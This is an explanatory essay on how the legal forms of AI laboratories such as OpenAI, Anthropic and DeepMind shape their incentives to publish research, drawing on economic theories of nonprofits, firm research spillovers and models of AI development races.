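# Nonprofit status and publication practices of AI laboratories: effects on incentives, openness and the spread of capabilities insights

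## The organisations, their legal forms and the kinds of disclosure

AI laboratories are organisations that develop advanced AI models. Some are charities, some are companies with shareholders, and some are departments of much larger companies. They also differ in what they publish. A few release nearly everything an outsider would need to rebuild a model, while others publish only a product announcement and test scores. A laboratory that is not owned by investors seems to have less reason to guard its methods, so nonprofits might publish more. If they do, their rivals should learn faster, which would shorten the lead time (the period in which a developer has something that others cannot yet match) and speed up diffusion (the spread of an idea or ability from its first developer to everyone else).

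People disagree about whether faster diffusion would be welcome. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, acknowledge that openness lets startups and independent researchers take part in AI development, but also lets adversaries skip years of work and billions of dollars of spending. The argument has also reached the courts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work in the open, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it for abandoning that purpose. In May 2026 a jury decided that he had waited too long to sue. The legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, point out that this ruling was about timing and did not settle whether he was right.

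### Four legal forms

For each legal form, it helps to ask who can dismiss the laboratory's leaders and who receives any surplus.

A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn a surplus and pay its staff well, but it cannot distribute the surplus to the people who control it (the non-distribution constraint), so the money has to serve the organisation's stated purpose. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive. No shareholders can vote out the board, and a public official does some of the oversight that owners would do elsewhere. In California, the attorney general has the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, according to a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. This supervision covers assets and purposes, and the board and its managers ordinarily decide whether to publish a particular paper.

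A nonprofit can also control a company that has investors. OpenAI has had this form since 2019, and it limited what investors could earn (a capped-profit company) until October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The chief executive answers to the company's board, so the Foundation exercises control over him through its choice of directors. (The memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not describe its power to remove them as "sole", so the campaign group Not For Private Gain calls the power to remove non-exclusive.) When the new structure took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%, so about a quarter of any gain went to the Foundation.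 The Foundation will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

The evidence on how much control the nonprofit has in practice is mixed. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but Microsoft and the employees objected and he returned within five days. Murray and Andhov take this as proof that commercial interests had won. The 2025 plan also put every Foundation director on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) reports Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial that his committee had used its authority to delay model releases.

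The memorandum contains very few publication requirements. The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, which describes the principles for carrying out its mission, and a yearly report on its progress, but the memorandum does not require it to publish research papers, code or weights. The nonprofit gets access to the company's advanced research on terms that must preserve the value of the intellectual property, a condition that, if anything, encourages secrecy.

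OpenAI Group and its rival Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which have shareholders but whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Delaware law allows the board of such a company to pursue shareholders' financial interests together with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a specific public benefit written into its certificate. Otherwise it works much like any company. Shareholders normally elect the directors, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the surplus belongs to the shareholders. The board has a lot of discretion in how it pursues the public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity in the long term, and a director could cite that in favour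 of either publishing a discovery or withholding it.

An independent trust holds a special share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the seven founders together hold another that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public has been able to buy shares since 19 November 2026 but cannot outvote the trust or the founders. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can elect and remove a majority of the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trust's share carries no claim on profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation grows richer as OpenAI does. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together,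 to overrule the trust.

The last form is the research unit inside a listed company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta employs its own AI researchers. Such a unit has no owners of its own and no separate legal purpose. The parent's executives can replace its head or merge it with another team, and whatever it earns goes to the parent's shareholders. Elon Musk's xAI has joined this group as part of his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Listed companies must disclose a lot about their accounts, ownership and risks to investors, but stock exchanges don't require them to explain how to train a model.

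DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, fits none of the four. It is a privately held company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer.

| Laboratory | Legal form in late 2026 | Who can dismiss the leadership | Who gains from a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Shareholders, including the Foundation (26% in October 2025) |
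| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | The board; a trust elects four of seven directors | Shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Research unit of a listed company | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | AI teams within a listed company | Meta's management | Meta's shareholders |
| xAI | Part of a listed company, SpaceX | SpaceX's management | SpaceX's shareholders |
| DeepSeek | Private company | Its owners | Its owners |
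| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | Its board | No private person; the money stays with the purpose |

### Levels of disclosure

Disclosure comes in degrees. Roughly from least to most, a laboratory can reveal that a result exists, the model's test scores, the idea behind it, the full method, the code, the training data, and finally the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Most of these were disclosed for LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023.

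Suppose Meta had announced only that it had a model less than a tenth the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 that performed about as well. A rival could not copy anything from that announcement, but it would know that such a model was possible and could move people and computers onto the problem with less fear of wasting them. Test scores would also show the rival on which tasks the small model did well and by how much, and give it a target for its own attempts. It would be much more useful to the rival to learn the idea behind the model, which was to train a small model on far more text than was then usual for its size. A competent team that knows this can start experimenting the same week, although it still has to find out how much text to use, of what kind, and with which settings.

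The full method supplies those answers. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, list the components of a model and what access to each one allows an outsider to do. Take the hyperparameters, the settings that govern the model's design and its training. Finding good ones takes an expensive search, and a rival who knows them can skip the search and get a better model from the same computing budget. Training code removes the remaining guesswork about how the steps fit together, and code for cleaning data lets an outsider put new text into the shape that the model expects. With the training data as well, the rival can train the model from beginning to end. (Meta named the sources of LLaMA's data but did not publish the assembled collection.)

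Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, which only large technology companies, states and well-funded startups could afford. The cost of matching an old model falls quickly. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally capable model was in theory available for $450,000. But the cost of keeping up with the leaders has risen. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal.

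Anyone who has a model's weights and architecture (the code that specifies its structure) can run the model or adapt it to a new task at very low cost, without paying to train it. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved case by case, but someone leaked them about a week later. Seger and colleagues expect such leaks to be frequent, since the files usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and are easy to pass on without trace. A model has open weights when its laboratory deliberately publishes them for anyone to run or modify. The laboratory cannot take them back afterwards, just as Meta could not after the leak.

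The order is only rough because laboratories skip levels; many, for example, release weights but say little about data. Licences can also restrict use. Meta's next model, Llama 2, had open weights, but its licence barred people from using its outputs to train other language models. Such rules are hard to enforce once the files are out. Nobel and colleagues would rather drop the single scale and rate each component separately, including some missing from the list above, such as the people who build a system and records of how it runs. The people matter because they have practical know-how that publishing every file would not pass on. Seger and colleagues count this tacit knowledge, which only certain researchers and engineers have, among the things a rival may need to train an advanced model.

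Even a rough scale of disclosure prevents mistakes. Murray and Andhov write that the inner workings of GPT-3 remained secret. OpenAI withheld the weights, but it published a long paper describing the model's architecture, size and training data mixture. A rival with enough computers could learn much more from that paper than from no publication at all.

### An insight and a copy

A capabilities insight is knowledge of an idea or method that helps a developer build a more capable model. For example, DeepMind's researchers reported in 2022 that the large language models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. DeepMind never released Chinchilla, but it published the finding, and Meta, a competitor, used it as part of the idea behind LLaMA.

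The LLaMA leak did more or less the reverse, letting thousands of people run a capable model without learning how to train one. A copy gives its holder a fixed level of ability, immediately and cheaply. An insight is of no use until somebody spends money on training, but it can then be applied to later models too. The two overlap somewhat, since a rival can study a copy and use it as a starting point for experiments. But a laboratory that guards its weights and publishes its methods may keep its model out of the wrong hands and still lose its lead time.

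### Why the causes are hard to separate

One way to find out whether legal form affects openness is to watch a laboratory that changes its form. OpenAI seems well suited to this, and its history could be read as that of a charity that became less open once it had investors. In 2019 it created its capped-profit company and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. That same year it released the language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with weaker versions, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a paid service. By 2025 its yearly revenue had passed $20 billion.

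But the models were also seen as increasingly dangerous over the same years, and OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for holding back GPT-2. It announced that decision in February 2019, a month before it announced the new company, but its plans for raising money were presumably well advanced by then, so the order of events does little to separate the possible causes. Legal form, revenue and perceived danger all changed within a short period, and any of them could explain why a laboratory publishes less.

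Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, so its basic legal form has not changed, but its commercial growth and the risks of its models are still hard to separate. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and that Anthropic warned in the same prospectus of new bioweapons and of AI that humans can no longer understand or control. The growth and the warnings are probably connected, because a more capable model sells better and can do more harm. It also costs more to train, so the laboratory needs investors, and investors want a legal form that lets it pay them.

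Asking laboratories why they withhold work only partly reveals their motives. Seger and colleagues describe large laboratories as restricting access because of both competitive concerns and worries about misuse, and a company that withholds a method for commercial reasons has an incentive to mention the risk of misuse first.

Alphabet and Meta were listed companies well before 2019 and still are, so if their laboratories publish less than they used to, a change of legal form cannot be the reason. There is no nonprofit with a leading model and no investors to compare with these companies. The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit, but its models are far smaller than OpenAI's and bring in no comparable revenue, so any difference in openness between the two could come from size or revenue rather than legal form.

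## Economic theory: why a laboratory publishes or withholds

Economic theories of nonprofits mostly concern hospitals, schools and charities, and theories of company research mostly concern manufacturers. Together, they give some reason to think that a nonprofit laboratory would publish more than a company in the same position. They also suggest the difference shrinks as the laboratory's computing bills grow.

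### What the ban on distributing profits changes

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, recounts the leading theory of why nonprofits exist, which Henry Hansmann set out in 1980 and called contract failure. A donor who pays for meals in a distant country can't see whether anyone ate them, and parents can inspect a nursery's building but not how its staff behave all day. A contract that promises good quality is of little use to people who can't tell whether it has been kept, and an owner who cuts corners keeps the savings. The managers of a nonprofit can't keep the savings, so they have less reason to cheat, and donors and customers have more reason to trust them.

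Openness is also hard to check. A donor who funds a laboratory because it promises to publish can count its papers, but cannot tell how many results its staff never wrote up, or whether a paper leaves out a setting the method needs to work.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a model. A founder chooses a legal form, sells a product at a price that reflects the quality buyers expect, and then decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality. Lowering it saves money but harms the founder in other ways, such as by damaging their reputation or troubling their conscience. The founder of a for-profit company keeps every dollar saved, while the founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on perquisites such as better offices or longer holidays, which they value less than cash, at perhaps 50 cents per dollar.

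Suppose a cut in quality would do $100 of damage to the founder's reputation. The founder of a company makes the cut if it saves more than $100. The founder of a nonprofit, who receives the savings as perquisites, values each dollar saved at 50 cents and so makes the cut only if it saves more than $200. In the model's notation, c′(q) is the cost of a little more quality, b is the non-cash harm to the founder from providing a little less, and d is the value to the founder of a dollar of perquisites. The company chooses the quality at which c′(q) = b, and the nonprofit chooses the quality at which c′(q) = b/d. Because d is less than one and each improvement costs more than the last, the nonprofit chooses higher quality. Buyers foresee this and pay more, so even an entirely selfish founder may prefer to run a nonprofit.

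But a founder who chooses nonprofit status gives up more when potential profits are large, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. The commitment also fails if the founder can collect the money as a nonprofit, convert it into a company and keep the profits. They thought American law was a fairly good safeguard because it restricts the use of profits after a conversion. Even so, a researcher who joins a nonprofit laboratory because of its principles has to guess whether investors will one day own part of it.

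Not everyone accepts contract failure as the explanation. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the idea fits donors but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve their own customers. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), buyers now know far more than they did when Hansmann wrote, partly through sources such as university rankings. It adds that dental practices are mostly for-profit, even though patients can hardly judge the work, and proposes that an organisation's purpose helps to explain why nonprofits succeed. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating. The objection has some force against Glaeser and Shleifer's model,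 which assumes that both managers face the same non-cash penalty for cheating. A nonprofit manager with little to gain might still cheat if the penalty were also small.

The theory is also hard to test. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that some studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit hospitals did not find a clear difference in quality. They argue that the things a court can't verify are also hard for researchers to measure. They may be right, and the same problem would apply to AI, since two laboratories could publish the same number of papers but differ greatly in what they leave out.

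Applying the model to publication raises a bigger difficulty. Its buyers pay for the quality they get, whereas a published method helps outsiders who pay nothing, including rivals. The non-distribution constraint makes losing money matter less, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to publish. That reason has to come from the nonprofit's stated purpose or the convictions of the people in charge. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions and organisations, makes the general point that people who can't take profits home will weigh profit differently against their other goals. If they care about preventing misuse, they may give up revenue to keep a method secret.

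### Why a company publishes at all

A company with shareholders has commercial reasons to publish, and hiring is probably the main one. Researchers like to choose their own problems and have colleagues know what they found. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) argue in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* that an employer who takes away scientists' control over their work has to pay them more. They cite a study of biologists' job offers that found lower pay where employers allowed such freedom or encouraged publication. A researcher who leaves can also become a competitor. According to *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026), an unsigned essay on AI companies, Yann LeCun left Meta and founded his own company partly because he thought Meta was restricting publication.

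Published research also builds a firm's reputation with investors, prospective customers and regulators, according to Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*. They add that a firm with active scientists is better able to understand and use what universities discover. This benefit comes from doing research and does not strictly require publishing it, though scientists who never publish may find it harder to exchange ideas with other researchers.

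Laboratories disclose some work to shape what others build. Anthropic made its Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools, free for anyone to use, and the unsigned essay reports that OpenAI and Google adopted it. A company whose format becomes the standard doesn't have to rebuild its products around somebody else's. This kind of openness does little to shorten a laboratory's lead, because the format doesn't reveal how to train a model.

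A company may also give away what economists call a complement, something its customers use together with the product it sells. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it gains when models become cheap and plentiful, which is the essay's explanation for why Nvidia publishes software for running them. Meta earns its money from advertising. Its free Llama models supply its own apps and make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so releasing the weights would give away their product. Meta's position could change, however, and according to the essay it was also developing a closed model by 2026.

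A company's interest in secrecy therefore depends on how much revenue it gets from having a better model than its rivals, rather than on its total revenue. Alphabet could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from advertising and still lose little by publishing a method, if the method doesn't protect that revenue.

### What rivals gain

A laboratory that publishes its research loses lead time over its competitors. A company that patents a drug can publish the formula and still keep competitors out of the market for years. However, the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* explains that patents typically do not cover research itself, only the products and processes that come from it, and that firms often publish their research in journals where rivals can read it.

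Patents look weaker still for AI training methods. An owner can enforce a patent only after detecting infringement, and a rival can use a training method privately, then sell access to the finished model without revealing how it was made. Patenting the method would also disclose it to the whole industry. A laboratory that wants to protect a capabilities insight will therefore often do better to keep it secret.

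How much a laboratory gains by withholding an idea depends on how soon others would have had the same idea. The unsigned essay claims that peers would rediscover or reverse-engineer most new designs within weeks or months, which would make secrecy nearly pointless, but it gives no measurements to support this claim.

Arora and his co-authors model the trade-off with two competing firms, only one of which does research. Its research makes its own inventions cheaper to develop, but some of the knowledge reaches the rival and makes the rival's inventions cheaper too. The firm therefore keeps adding research until

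saving on its own inventions = cost of the research + profit lost to the better-equipped rival.

If the rival gets better at using the research, the last term grows and the firm loses value. The firm will usually also do less research, although the model allows exceptions when each firm adjusts its plans to the other's.

To test this, Arora and colleagues followed 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturing firms from 1980 to 2015. They counted the firms' scientific papers and checked whose patents cited them. A citation in the firm's own patent showed that it had used its research, and a citation in a rival's patent showed that the research had leaked. Investors valued a firm's research more when the firm used it and less when rivals did. The published version (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) reports that firms also produce more research when they use it themselves and less when rivals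 use it. Citations from rivals' patents rose faster over the period than those from the firms' own patents, which may be part of why companies moved money from research to product development.

Xerox is their example of both effects. In the 1970s its Palo Alto laboratory made discoveries that Apple, Microsoft and 3Com turned into products, but it also gave Xerox the laser printer, which was close to the company's main business and for a time paid for the laboratory. Google's Transformer, the 2017 design on which OpenAI built its GPT models, can be compared with the Xerox case.

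The evidence supports the idea that rivalry discourages open research, but it has limits when applied to AI. The working paper does not claim that the relationships are causal, although it tries to get closer to causation by using tax credits that encouraged rivals to patent. More importantly, it measures research by counting papers, so a firm that stopped doing research looks the same as one that continued in secret. If an AI laboratory continues its research in secret, rivals lose access to its ideas while it goes on improving its models.

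### When research moves under a company's control

Aghion and his co-authors study the related question of when an idea should pass from a university to a company. Their model leaves out leaks to rivals. Academic scientists choose their own projects and publish the results. A company can tell its scientists what to work on but has to pay them more to accept this, and it may buy an idea on the condition that nobody publishes it.

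They imagine a drug that is worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. After the first stage, the chance that the other nine will succeed might be only one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million. An academic scientist costs $100,000 a year and a company scientist $200,000. We add two assumptions to their example: a scientist working full time on the drug has a 1% chance of completing the stage in a year, and a scientist left alone would spend half the time on something else. Directing the scientist then raises the yearly chance of success by half a percentage point. This is worth $50,000 at the first stage, which is less than the extra $100,000 in pay, and $50 million at the last stage.

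Research should start with people who are free to follow their interests and move to a company in its later stages. If a company takes over too soon, it may hire too few scientists, or put them all on a project close to market and drop a more basic one that would eventually have been worth more. If the idea had stayed public, some academics would probably have worked on each project.

Aghion and colleagues suspect that universities can credibly promise scientists freedom because they are nonprofits. A university administrator gains little by supervising scientists closely, unlike a chief executive whose pay depends on the share price. A nonprofit AI laboratory might make the same promise, but the promise would lose credibility once the work was close to a product that could earn billions. AI research can reach that point quickly, since a new training method may go into a commercial model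 within months. A binding promise is also less necessary when researchers can easily leave a company that stops publishing for one that still publishes.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are invented to show the trade-off. A laboratory employs 200 researchers at $1 million each, a payroll of $200 million. If it publishes, the researchers accept 10% less pay, which saves $20 million a year. If it withholds its methods, it keeps lead time worth 1% of its revenue.

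If secrecy is worth 1% of revenue and publishing saves the company $20 million on researchers' pay, the company publishes when its revenue is below $2 billion and withholds when it is above. Secrecy is worth $5 million at revenue of $500 million and $200 million at revenue of $20 billion. Stronger competition lowers the threshold. If lead time is worth 2% of revenue, the company stops publishing at $1 billion. A shortage of researchers raises the threshold. At $3 million per researcher, the saving on pay is $60 million and the threshold is $6 billion.

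The result depends on revenue growing faster than the research payroll. If the payroll always equalled 10% of revenue, the saving from publishing would be 1% of revenue, the same as the value of lead time, and growth would not affect the choice. A laboratory that hires researchers as fast as it gains customers could keep publishing for a long time.

A real laboratory also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could impose an embargo, a fixed delay before a finished paper is published. If a six-month embargo preserves 80% of the value of lead time and 75% of the saving on pay, it is the best choice for any revenue between $625 million and $7.5 billion. The value of lead time also differs from paper to paper. A study of how a model represents grammar might be worth nothing to a competitor, in which case the laboratory could publish it at any level of revenue.

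Now suppose that the laboratory is a nonprofit whose leaders care about outsiders, and that its papers give outsiders help worth $30 million a year. If the leaders value a dollar of the laboratory's money at a full dollar, they publish until secrecy would bring in $50 million, which happens when revenue reaches $5 billion. If, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, they value that dollar at only 50 cents, they publish until revenue reaches $8 billion. In general, the revenue threshold is $2 billion + ($3 billion / v), where v is the value in dollars that they place on an extra dollar for the laboratory.

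| Who decides | Value placed on an extra dollar of revenue | Revenue at which publishing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company that ignores outsiders | Any | $2 billion |
| Nonprofit with money to spare | $0.50 | $8 billion |
| Nonprofit that can use every dollar | $1 | $5 billion |
| Nonprofit short of computing power | $2 | $3.5 billion |
| Nonprofit that may fall out of the race | $10 | $2.3 billion |

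The last two rows most closely describe a nonprofit that wants to build leading models. A hospital's director eventually runs out of useful perquisites to buy and loses interest in additional profit, but a laboratory can always use more computing power. More computing power means better models, which the laboratory's leaders may sincerely believe they need to serve the nonprofit's purpose. They would then value an extra dollar at more than a dollar, even though they couldn't keep any of it themselves, and would behave much as a company does.

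Donations could relieve this pressure. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an unrestricted gift improves quality because it makes the nonprofit less eager for revenue. But donors give a dollar less for each dollar of other income a nonprofit finds, and gifts could hardly pay for computing on the scale of Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion. That leaves investors, who will ask how the laboratory intends to stay ahead of its rivals. A nonprofit that controls a company can refuse to protect the company's lead time, but it may then have to raise money on worse terms.

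The calculation also assumes that the nonprofit's leaders want outsiders to have the methods. If they thought publication did $30 million of harm, they would withhold at revenue levels where a company would still publish. Leaders who valued an extra dollar at $1 would never publish, because the harm would exceed the $20 million saved on pay. Leaders who valued it at $2 would publish only while revenue was below $500 million.

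### Predictions that evidence could contradict

These theories lead to several predictions about AI laboratories.

- Closure should follow revenue from models. As this revenue outgrows the research payroll, a laboratory should publish less, whatever its legal form. A laboratory that closed long before it had anything to sell, or expected to, would count against the prediction.
- Closure should also follow rivalry. A laboratory should withhold more when competitors are close enough behind to use its methods, and companies that earn their money from chips or advertising should stay open for longer than companies that sell access to models.
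- Legal form should shift the threshold without removing it. At the same revenue and with the same rivals, a nonprofit that values openness should publish more than a company, but it should become less open as it needs more money for computing.
- Laboratories should first delay or withhold the methods that help rivals most, and carry on publishing work with little commercial value. The total number of papers could therefore hold steady while capabilities insights disappear from them.
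- When laboratories compete harder for researchers, they should publish more, or at least close more slowly.

Fear of misuse could produce some of the same patterns, since revenue and danger have grown together. But the two motives would lead laboratories to treat a method differently if it made a model cheaper to run without giving it any new ability. A laboratory protecting its revenue would hide the method early. One worried only about misuse would have little reason to hide it, unless the lower cost itself made dangerous uses affordable.

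## Theory of openness in a race to build dangerous technology

So far, losing a lead has meant losing revenue, but it could also be dangerous. A laboratory that is well ahead can stop to fix a fault in its model, but one with a rival close behind may feel it has to carry on.

### Which kinds of openness are risky

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) asks whether openness is good for the world rather than for the laboratory. He judges it by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design very advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have such AI to use it for the common good.

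Bostrom worries mainly about openness in science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose that developers can only build a safety mechanism once the rest of the system works, and that it takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can build it and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead will be overtaken unless all its rivals stop too. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them won't. A small lead is also a problem if safety makes the AI less effective. He imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer far ahead could choose.

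Openness may also speed up AI research in general, but Bostrom expects this effect to be modest. His assessment of openness differs depending on what a laboratory discloses.

| Openness about | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, risky late in a race | Rivals draw level with the leader |
| Data | Similar to science and code | Many datasets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
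| Safety methods | Good, if they reveal little else | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share in a success have less reason to cut corners |

California's memorandum with OpenAI happens to make a similar distinction, since it requires the company to publish documents about goals and progress rather than methods.

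Whether openness about science is wise depends on timing. Ideas published long before AI becomes dangerous will probably have spread by then anyway, so a laboratory could publish early and close later. But if a laboratory can stop being open whenever it likes, nobody can treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom adds that closing may be harder than opening, in which case a laboratory that starts open gives up a useful option. The case for publishing early has also weakened since 2017, now that a leading laboratory warns its own investors about new bioweapons.

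### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

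A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

Suppose all the teams can see one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level and e is the enmity between teams. The second team gives up if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently if s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e. With enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 30% chance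 of being safe if its lead is 0.3 and a 60% chance if its lead is 0.6.

Now suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because nobody knows how hard the AI is to build. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation. If one of n teams cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and then the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

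In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

The chance that the race ends in disaster follows from the paper's formulas. These are some examples:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
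| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by dropping a precaution, but if it knows that a rival is just behind, dropping one could decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. Knowing every team's capability isn't always the most dangerous, though, as the fourth race in the table shows.

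The information in this model is about how far teams have got, and no team learns methods from another. A laboratory that kept its methods secret but advertised its test scores would still give rivals the kind of information that raises the risk. Bostrom draws the same distinction in a note, saying that openness about capabilities could make the race worse even if it helped nobody design an AI.

In this model, publishing methods would bring the teams' capabilities closer together. Since only the differences between teams decide who wins, this has the same effect as reducing µ, the spread of capabilities. If publication halved µ from 2 to 1, the risk in a race between two bitter rivals with full information would rise from 42% to 67%. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, e. If enmity also halved, the risk would return to 42%, because with full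 information it depends only on µ divided by e. The model therefore doesn't settle whether publishing is dangerous unless one knows how much it reduces enmity.

The model also leaves out an important benefit of openness, which is that an outsider who reads a developer's work might notice a danger the developer missed. It assumes that teams know exactly how much danger they add when they drop a precaution, which real developers don't.

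### Attackers and defenders

Besides rival laboratories, published AI research can help both people who want to misuse AI and people who want to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask which of these two groups it helps more. They wrote after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, when other researchers were defending full publication with arguments from computer security.

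Publishing a software flaw often makes people safer. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, the maker can usually fix it within weeks, and many users receive the fix automatically. AI misuse can be harder to fix because it often exploits ordinary social habits, such as recognising people by voice. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. No software update can change how people recognise one another. A program that detected fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

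Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than it prevents it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They rely on examples and reasoning, and don't count the attacks that publication caused or prevented. They also set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which could outweigh the harm.

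Their account of who gains from a publication also helps in thinking about rivals. The readers who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. A scientific insight therefore most helps strong teams that nearly found it themselves, while code and weights mainly help weaker or poorer ones. This suggests that a laboratory that publishes a capabilities insight mainly helps the well-funded followers most likely to catch up with it.

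A researcher may justify publishing by arguing that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten laboratories could each publish on the grounds that the other nine were about to. But a laboratory may still gain little by withholding its work if the others don't do the same.

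### How diffusion limits a lead

Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives equations for how diffusion affects a lead. The paper is about a pause in AI development agreed between two countries, but the same equations can describe two laboratories. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. The further behind it is, the more there is to learn, so diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month.

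In Gan's full model, research speeds up as the AI improves. A simplified version holds each side's own rate of progress constant, so that

change in the gap = leader's own rate − follower's own rate − (diffusion rate × gap).

The gap stops changing when the two sides advance at the same speed, which happens at

gap = (leader's own rate − follower's own rate) / diffusion rate.

Suppose the leader advances by 10 units of capability a year and the follower by 6 through its own research. At a diffusion rate of 0.5, the gap settles at 8 units, where the follower gains another 4 units a year from diffusion and keeps pace. At a diffusion rate of 0.25, the gap must reach 16 units for the follower to gain the same 4 units a year. Halving the diffusion rate therefore doubles the lead, from about 10 months to about 19.

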